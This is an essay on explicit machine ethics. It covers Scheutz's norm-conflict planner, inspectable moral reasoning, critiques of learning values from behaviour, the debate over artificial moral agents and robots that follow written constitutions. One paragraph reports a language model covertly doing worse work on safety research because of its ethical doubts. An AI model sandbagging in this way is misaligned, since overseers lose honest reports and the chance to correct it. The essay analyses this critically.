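| Glass, robot cannot warn the human | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | Vacuum |
| Glass, robot can warn a human who is on the phone | Warn, then leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | Interrupt the call |

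The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 times the 0.125 probability that the human walks in. The 103.96 is 3.96 for probably interrupting the call plus 100 for leaving the glass on the floor forever, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

These are sensible choices, but the last one depends on the discount factor. If *γ* were 0.999, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would damage itself vacuuming up the glass to avoid it. Kasenberg and Scheutz included the discount factor to keep the sums finite, but here its value also determines the answer to a moral question. They acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

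The weights have a similar effect. With these numbers, an injury to a human that is certain to happen outweighs violating all the other norms forever, which would carry a total penalty of 20,600. But a one-step injury with a probability below 0.5% has an expected penalty below 200, so the robot would accept that risk to a person to spare itself one step of damage. An owner who read the list of four norms would be unlikely to notice this, and might not agree with it. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention strict rankings of norms as an alternative for future work.

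Someone also has to supply the planner's weights. Malle and colleagues want the robot to resolve conflicts by how strongly the community demands each norm, and they cite this planner as an example. But their scale runs from 0 to 1, the planner's weights run from 1 to 40,000, and the 2019 paper gives no way to convert one into the other. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz take a set of norms as given and compute the weights from observed behaviour. A robot using those weights would have the priorities people act on, which may be worse than the priorities they would defend.

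Two limits make the method hard to use outside a simulation. First, the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. The robot can keep or suspend each norm at each step, so four norms allow 16 combinations and 20 allow more than a million. It would have to discard most of its norms as irrelevant before planning, and a mistake in recognising the context could make it discard one that applied. Second, the planner assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action. If designers cannot foresee every situation when they build in safeguards, they could not include every situation in such a model either.

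### What "inspectable" can mean

Scheutz and his co-authors call for inspectable moral reasoning in several places, but they do not always ask for the same thing. Kasenberg and Scheutz want norms that are explicit and "accessible to introspection", so that the robot can put them into words when somebody blames it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, want architectures to represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions. It helps to separate readable norms, a traceable inference from the norms to the choice, and an explanation that comes from the same computation as the choice, because a robot can have one without the others.

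| System | Readable norms | Traceable inference | Explanation from the same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order checks in DIARC | Yes | Yes, a short chain of rules | Partly |
| Norm-conflict planner | Yes, with weights | In principle, by recalculating the costs | None yet |
| Language model given written rules | Yes | Not with current methods | Unknown |

The order checks come closest to having all three. When the Nao refuses to walk off the edge, an engineer can trace the steps from the sonar reading to the belief, the possible harm and the missing goal. The spoken explanation comes from a separate function that looks up which facts blocked the goal. Its developers wrote the cases for this function by hand and want a more general mechanism. Because the explanation draws on the robot's actual beliefs, it is more trustworthy than an invented excuse, but it could still mislead. If an order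 was both unsafe and given by someone without the authority to do so, the robot might mention only one of these reasons.

The planner's four norms are easy to read, but its choices are harder to explain because it makes them by comparing expected costs over a great many possible futures. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave justification to future work. At every step, the robot also reviews its history and decides again which norms to count as suspended, in light of what has just happened. An explanation based on the latest of these decisions could therefore give a reason that the robot did not have when it acted. To avoid this, the robot would need to save its reasoning at each step.

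### The case for accountable design

Moor proposed judging a robot by its justifications. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject tests of this kind, in which a machine passes if its moral answers resemble a person's. A machine can pass by deception or with poor reasoning, and imitating people may hold it to a lower standard than it could reach. Arnold and Scheutz instead propose verification, for which designers should build the system so that its decisions explicitly follow from norms and its behavior can be reliably predicted by examining its decision process.

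This is a sensible demand of a manufacturer, who has access to the design, but behaviour alone may sometimes be enough. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test as a good sufficient condition for an AI acting morally, so a machine could pass without anyone examining how it works inside. The two positions partly address different questions, since a regulator deciding whether to allow a care robot into homes needs to know what it will do next year, not whether its past actions count as moral.

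In their 2017 paper, Arnold and colleagues apply the same concern to inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method in which a system observes people's behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical score that the behaviour seems to maximise. Stuart Russell and others had suggested this method as a way to align AI with human values. Arnold and colleagues reply that people judge an action by the intention, the reasons, the norms involved and what the agent would have done in other circumstances, as well as by the behaviour they can see.

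In one of their examples, an agent in a shop can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to it, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying gains 30, while stealing gains 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught, so an agent that maximises reward steals whenever that probability is below about 30%. A machine that learns from this agent learns to shoplift. They acknowledge that this problem affects any attempt to learn morality from observation. A program that inferred written norms from the same thief would also write down bad norms, but somebody could read and delete them.

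A more technical objection is that some norms depend on the past. Suppose a robot carries dirty and clean plates through the same corridor, and should then take the dirty ones to the sink and the clean ones to the cupboard. If its state description includes only "in the corridor", any reward function over states and actions has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice there. If the robot alternates between dirty and clean plates, that policy is wrong half the time. Arnold and colleagues prove this for a small abstract example with three states.

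Engineers can fix the problem by adding the relevant history to the state, but the learning method does not identify which history is relevant. Adding all of it would be impracticable, according to the paper, because the robot would never encounter the same state twice. This part of the argument is now outdated because modern neural networks take long histories as input and generalise across them fairly well. The proof therefore does not apply to a robot controlled by one.

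Malle and colleagues add that, regardless of memory, observation provides little evidence of prohibitions, because when people obey one there is usually nothing to see. It also provides little praise to learn from, since people are rarely praised for routine compliance such as standing in a queue. A system that learns only how to behave also cannot state what it has learned or recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no separate norms to compare.

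Both proposals include learning. Malle and colleagues would give a robot a starting set of norms and let it update them from instruction, observation and disapproval. Arnold and colleagues would let a robot learn whatever earns the most reward within limits set by explicit norms. In their example, a robot on a nine-square grid has two possible goals. A norm forbids the one that is easier to reach, so the robot learns the route to the other.

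### Language models with written rules

Scheutz's laboratory developed these methods before language models could control robots. In its 2025 work on robot constitutions, Google DeepMind instead gave a language model written rules of conduct and had it reject actions that broke them. This removes much of the work that kept the earlier systems small. Developers don't have to translate "do not hurt people" into temporal logic or list every kind of object that might hurt them, because the model can already interpret a wide range of rules and scenes, though imperfectly.

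Whether such a robot is an explicit ethical agent depends on whether one emphasises Scheutz's requirement for explicit norms or for explicit reasoning. The constitution provides explicit norms, since an owner can read it, object to a rule and change it. It is doubtful that the robot reasons explicitly, because the model applies the rules through calculations with billions of learned numbers. Nobody can currently trace those calculations from a given rule to a given action the way an engineer can trace the Nao's refusal.

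The model can explain itself in fluent English, and may even write out its reasoning before it acts, but the text may omit whatever determined the choice. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. A robot that did this would be harder to correct than one that openly refused, because its owner would not know there was an objection to discuss.

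Engineers can test whether a rule influences the robot's behaviour without understanding the calculations. They can change that one rule, present the same scenes again, and see whether the robot's choices change as the new rule requires. If they do, the rule influences behaviour at least in the scenes tested, which reading the constitution cannot establish. The test still falls short of the verification that Arnold and Scheutz want, because it gives no assurance about untested scenes.

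## Objections to explicit and top-down machine ethics, and the replies

Some philosophers think nobody should build explicit ethical agents, however readable their norms are. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons that machine ethicists give for this work, and Scheutz is one of their main targets. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons morally without live human input, about more than safety and security. They want a moratorium on the sale of robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, and they think the burden of proof is now on machine ethicists.

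### When possible harm calls for moral reasoning

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Scheutz's claim that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. They take this to imply that every autonomous robot that could harm its user needs moral reasoning, including industrial robots, some of which have killed people. They also count harm from personal data taken from home devices, which can lead to blackmail, stalking or a refused mortgage. They argue that if possible harm is the test, televisions, fridges and kettles need moral reasoning too, and they call that conclusion untenable.

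As an argument against Scheutz, this goes too far, because his first premise concerns robots that decide for themselves what to do, and a kettle doesn't. But the argument does have force for simple robots, since Scheutz's own examples include a vacuum cleaner. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* replies to the critique at length but gives up the general claim. It accepts that a toaster only has to be safe and reliable, and argues that some machines that could harm people should reason morally while others should not. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which consists mostly of individual replies, Ben Byford points out that networked household devices usually connect to a hub, where one moral agent could support the safety rules of them all. That would make moral reasoning for kettles easier to provide, but it wouldn't necessarily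 make anyone safer.

The critics also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a resident, so people train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech. Lives depend on it, but the human operator decides what to do.

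Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, replies that Corti is a poor test because it only assists a person. He argues that if a task requires moral judgement when people do it, automating the whole task also gives the machine the moral role. Alejandro Rosas, in the same paper, is less sure. He thinks that once Corti could judge the facts as reliably as a person, it could send ambulances on its own as an implicit agent, because the few moral rules it needs could be built in.

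In Scheutz's elder-care robot example, each seems partly right. When the connection fails, the robot's behavior determines whether the patient stays in pain, so somebody must have made a moral decision. But that person could be a designer who decided in advance that the robot would never give drugs without approval. The important question is whether designers can make good decisions of this kind in advance.

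Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, usefully distinguish causal complexity from moral complexity. A system that runs an automated factory may face countless physical situations, but if its only moral concern is to stop the machines when a person walks in, its designers can write that rule in full. Recognising the person may be hard, but that is a factual problem. A situation is morally complex if nobody can write a general, fully specific rule for it and the morally different cases are too varied to list. This can happen when a duty to protect a patient's health conflicts with a duty to respect the patient's choices, or when a machine must weigh false alarms against missed emergencies.

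By this test, Scheutz's cases of the cat and the warehouse worker are only causally complex. The elder-care case is morally complex if the right answer varies with the pain, the drug and the purpose of the consultation rule. This argument supports explicit agents in fewer settings than Scheutz wants, but the critics would find it harder to dismiss than his.

### Where safety features run out

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead make machines safe and restrict where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people do not use chainsaws in daycare centres. Even AlphaGo's designers cannot predict its next move, but the program hurts nobody because it only plays Go.

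Formosa and Ryan describe cases that safety features don't cover. A robot that never pushes anyone into a river might still leave a drowning person there. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine must put some patients' safety before that of others. A robot built only for safety might try to make a patient take medication the patient has refused. Formosa and Ryan would use a moral agent in such cases only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Fossa imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a care robot that keeps feeding her without physically hurting her.

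These cases show that ethics involves more than safety, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins also believe, but they are weaker evidence that the machine itself must reason. Formosa and Ryan's main example is a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, swerves into the lane with the fewest pedestrians because this maximises happiness. They class it as a simple explicit agent, but it applies one fixed rule. Cave and colleagues consider the ethical part of such a problem trivial, like that of a device that offers insulin when blood sugar reaches a set level. Rosas would have the law decide what cars should do in these crashes and build them as implicit agents that obey it. The patient who refuses medication is a better example, because the right response depends on details that a designer probably won't know beforehand.

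Restricting where a machine operates can also have drawbacks. Robbins later proposed "envelopment", modelled on the dishwasher, which avoids many hazards by washing dishes inside a box. Self-driving cars would have their own zones, with special markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that people would then depend on more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that a breakdown or a stray animal could still cause an emergency inside the zone. Waymo's driverless taxis now operate on ordinary streets, so closed zones look unnecessary. But if traffic law and collision avoidance are enough to make these cars acceptable, their success supports the critics' preference for safety engineering. A care robot is harder to envelop, because it has to share its space with the person it might hurt.

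Adam Poulsen proposes giving a robot both safeguards and moral reasoning, with the safeguards always taking priority. An autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user control the steering and speed, to preserve the user's independence, but take back control before a collision. This works well for wheelchairs, but in Scheutz's elder-care case the safeguard is the rule about consulting a supervisor, and obeying that rule leaves the patient in pain.

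### Disagreement about what to program

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins credit the philosopher Ryan Tonkens with the objection that people cannot agree on which ethical theory to program into a machine. Tonkens's better-known argument is that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's ethics, so the project would defeat itself. Formosa and Ryan treat this argument as a version of the worry that moral machines would be slaves, and think it has little force against limited machines without consciousness.

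The objection from disagreement doesn't depend on Tonkens, however. Formosa and Ryan answer that there is broad agreement on much of medical ethics and the rules of war, and that people make hard moral decisions despite disagreeing. Susan and Michael Anderson, who developed GenEth, say in their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on how they should behave. The two replies conflict over self-driving cars, which Formosa and Ryan would allow on the road even though people disagree about whom the cars should hit.

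Scheutz avoids part of this problem because his robots would follow a community's norms rather than a moral theory. Staff at a nursing home can agree to knock before entering a room without agreeing on a moral theory. But people in one community also disagree, and some of their disagreements may have no solution. Cave and colleagues explain that value monists think actions have a total ordering, in which any two can be ranked, while pluralists think they have only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked and some dilemmas without a correct answer.

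The norm-conflict planner from Scheutz's laboratory gives every course of action a single expected cost, so it can rank them even where pluralists would say that no ranking exists. A person in such a dilemma must also choose, but a manufacturer could build the same choice into every robot it sells. Cave and colleagues warn that this could spread one group's values to everyone else, perhaps by accident, and call it "value imperialism".

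### Whether people can write moral judgement down

Even people who agree may be unable to state what they agree on. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised this objection to autonomous weapons in 2015, arguing that a list of rules cannot capture human moral judgement.

In *Ethical Test Driven Development*, Highstead, West and colleagues show how quickly simple rules prove inadequate. They programmed a simulated agent to control a tram switch, improving its code after each failed test. With no code, the agent let the tram kill the person ahead. The next version always diverted the tram, which failed once there was somebody on the other track. A later version checked both tracks, and the last compared the number of people on each and saved five rather than one. They note that this version would still give the wrong answer, by most people's standards, if saving the five meant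 pushing a man off a bridge. The demonstration suggests that programmers will often discover a missing rule only when a case exposes it, though it doesn't prove that every set of rules must fail.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object more fundamentally that following an algorithm is never ethical behaviour. They reject the comparison between ethics and chess because winning at chess is a goal outside the player and limited to one activity, whereas in virtue ethics moral goodness is inseparable from the agent and covers everything the agent does. They may be right about what deserves to be called ethical, but Scheutz wants robots that do less harm, and a patient benefits from a painkiller whether or not the robot that gives it is virtuous.

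Formosa and Ryan point out that people also struggle to write down how to play Go expertly, yet programs have learned to do it. This doesn't help Scheutz much, because a network that learned moral judgement the way AlphaGo learned Go would have no readable norms. The Andersons' MedEthEx program is more useful to him. They say it used machine learning to extract a principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements, and that nobody had stated the principle before. If so, people can sometimes write down moral knowledge that experts had used without stating, at least in a narrow field.

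Scheutz's approach is not purely top-down. His chapter shows how simple rules can fail in dilemmas, and his laboratory's proposals, such as that of Arnold and colleagues, combine explicit norms with learning. The objection that programmers cannot think of every rule beforehand therefore doesn't apply to him. But however a robot acquires its norms, it has to apply their general terms to particular cases. For example, a norm against harming patients doesn't settle whether serving a patient a fourth glass of wine counts as harm.

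### Common sense and language models

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate how much depends on context with the example of an elderly person at home who asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. In Poulsen and colleagues, Erica Neely replies that the answer depends on the robot's purpose. If it only extends its owner's reach, it should fetch the wine, as a grabbing tool would. A care robot might refuse because the owner has asked it to look after their health, but in palliative care the owner's comfort could matter more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also describe a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking, even when she is trying to escape domestic violence. A programmer could add an exception for this case, but only if they had anticipated it.

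This objection was strong when Formosa and Ryan replied to it. They thought a general-purpose moral agent would probably need common sense and an understanding of language, which might require human-level AI. Language models have since weakened the objection considerably. Current models can explain why the woman might be an exception, or why a dying patient might reasonably have the wine, without a programmer listing either case. Google DeepMind's 2025 robot constitutions rely on this kind of understanding.

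Reiter, Norman and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey of the debate. They write that AI is still far from replacing human judgement in complex situations, and that developers generally test prototypes in controlled environments. But their source is a 2020 survey, which is too old to be good evidence about current models.

Two difficulties remain. A model that reasons well about a written description might still misread the same scene through a robot's camera. The robot's common sense would also come from the part of the system that nobody can interpret, so an inspector could confirm that the robot has a norm against harming patients without finding out what the robot will treat as harm.

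### Tampering and bad norms

Building ethics into a robot can also make it more dangerous. Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, reports in Poulsen and colleagues that he and Dieter Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. The change was this easy because all of the robot's ethical rules were in a few lines, creating a single point of vulnerability. Cave and colleagues add that a corrupted robot that was good at giving moral explanations could persuade people to accept serious wrongdoing.

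A defender of explicit norms could reply that tampering is easier to find when people can read the norms. This advantage is limited, because a manufacturer can detect unauthorised changes by comparing the robot's software with a digitally signed original, which works just as well for an unreadable neural network. Readable norms are more valuable when the original itself is bad, since a harmful norm would still have a valid signature.

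Highstead and colleagues suggest letting people inspect the test cases used to develop a robot's ethics, partly to catch deliberately unethical designs. They compare such designs to the android in the film *Alien*, which has orders to bring back the creature and treat the crew as expendable. But inspection works only if someone independent has access to the test cases and examines them. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who gives the robot false information without changing its norms.

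Winfield concludes that explicit agents would need stricter verification and oversight than other robots, and he doubts that using them in the real world is wise. But he considers the proposed moratorium premature. In 2019 he knew of only a handful of laboratory prototypes, and nobody had begun to develop explicit agents commercially.

### Trust and the word "moral"

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, object to how people describe these machines. They argue that publicity about one of Winfield's experiments, in which a simulated robot tried to stop simulated humans from falling into a hole, misleadingly suggested that the robot was making ethical decisions. In their view, such decisions must be part of a process by which an agent develops ethical expertise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that the word "moral" encourages users to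 believe that a robot cares about them, and that this could also increase its maker's profits.

Neely replies that the main ethical theories don't require feelings, so a machine could follow one without appearing to have any. Machine ethicists disagree about whether robots should imitate feelings. Rosas would allow it in care robots that genuinely follow ethical principles, but the Andersons think it wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them. Formosa and Ryan compare the robot to an actor, who pretends without deceiving anyone, though they concede that young children may not understand the difference. The comparison also fails for a person with dementia who doesn't know that the robot is pretending. Engineers can avoid most of this problem, since a robot can have explicit norms without having a human face, imitating emotion or being advertised as moral.

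Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it inconsistent to argue that robots need morality because complex machines are unpredictable, and then expect people to trust those robots. Winfield, too, doubts that ethical behaviour would increase trust. He thinks a robot should be able to answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?", so that its user can learn to predict what it will do. Explicit norms could help a robot answer, but users would have reason to trust it only if it then did what it had said.

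### Who remains responsible

Responsibility is the most discussed topic in the ten papers from 2017 to 2024 that Reiter and colleagues surveyed. They class one paper, by Formosa and Ryan, as openly in favour of developing artificial moral agents. They class two as against, one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins and one by the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, and the other seven as neutral. These counts don't measure opinion across the field, because a single reviewer selected the papers and favoured philosophical work over technical work and user studies. The survey also does not include the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, whose eight authors all think the research has considerable value.

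Sharkey argues that because people are always involved in creating or training a machine, they cannot pass their responsibility to it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants robots to remain tools, with owners who are responsible for them. Neither argument rules out storing norms in a robot. Fossa believes that Bryson and similar critics object to machines as full, responsible moral agents, and that they would not oppose autonomous tools that respect moral constraints. An explicit agent in Moor's sense can be such a tool, since it needs neither consciousness nor free will.

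People might nevertheless stop taking responsibility in practice. Cave and colleagues describe an "automation paradox" in which automation hides people's incompetence, erodes the skills of competent people, and tends to fail in the unusual situations where people most need those skills. They mention Air France Flight 447, which crashed after the pilots responded poorly to a stall. If a care-home robot asked staff for help only when its norms conflicted, it would handle the ordinary cases itself, and staff might get little practice at deciding when to override a patient's wishes. They would then have to decide the hardest cases, perhaps at very short notice.

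Formosa and Ryan take the loss of moral skills seriously and advise caution about using such robots in care work. They think regulation can deal with gaps in responsibility, for example through a compulsory tax or insurance for users of self-driving cars. This would compensate victims but not identify who made the mistake.

Explicit norms could make it easier to hold people responsible. If a robot left a patient in pain because of a written rule about consulting a supervisor, investigators could find the rule and ask who wrote it and why. With a learned policy, the same decision might result from thousands of examples that nobody had chosen with such a patient in mind. The written rule would help as long as the care home did not simply accept the robot's own justification.
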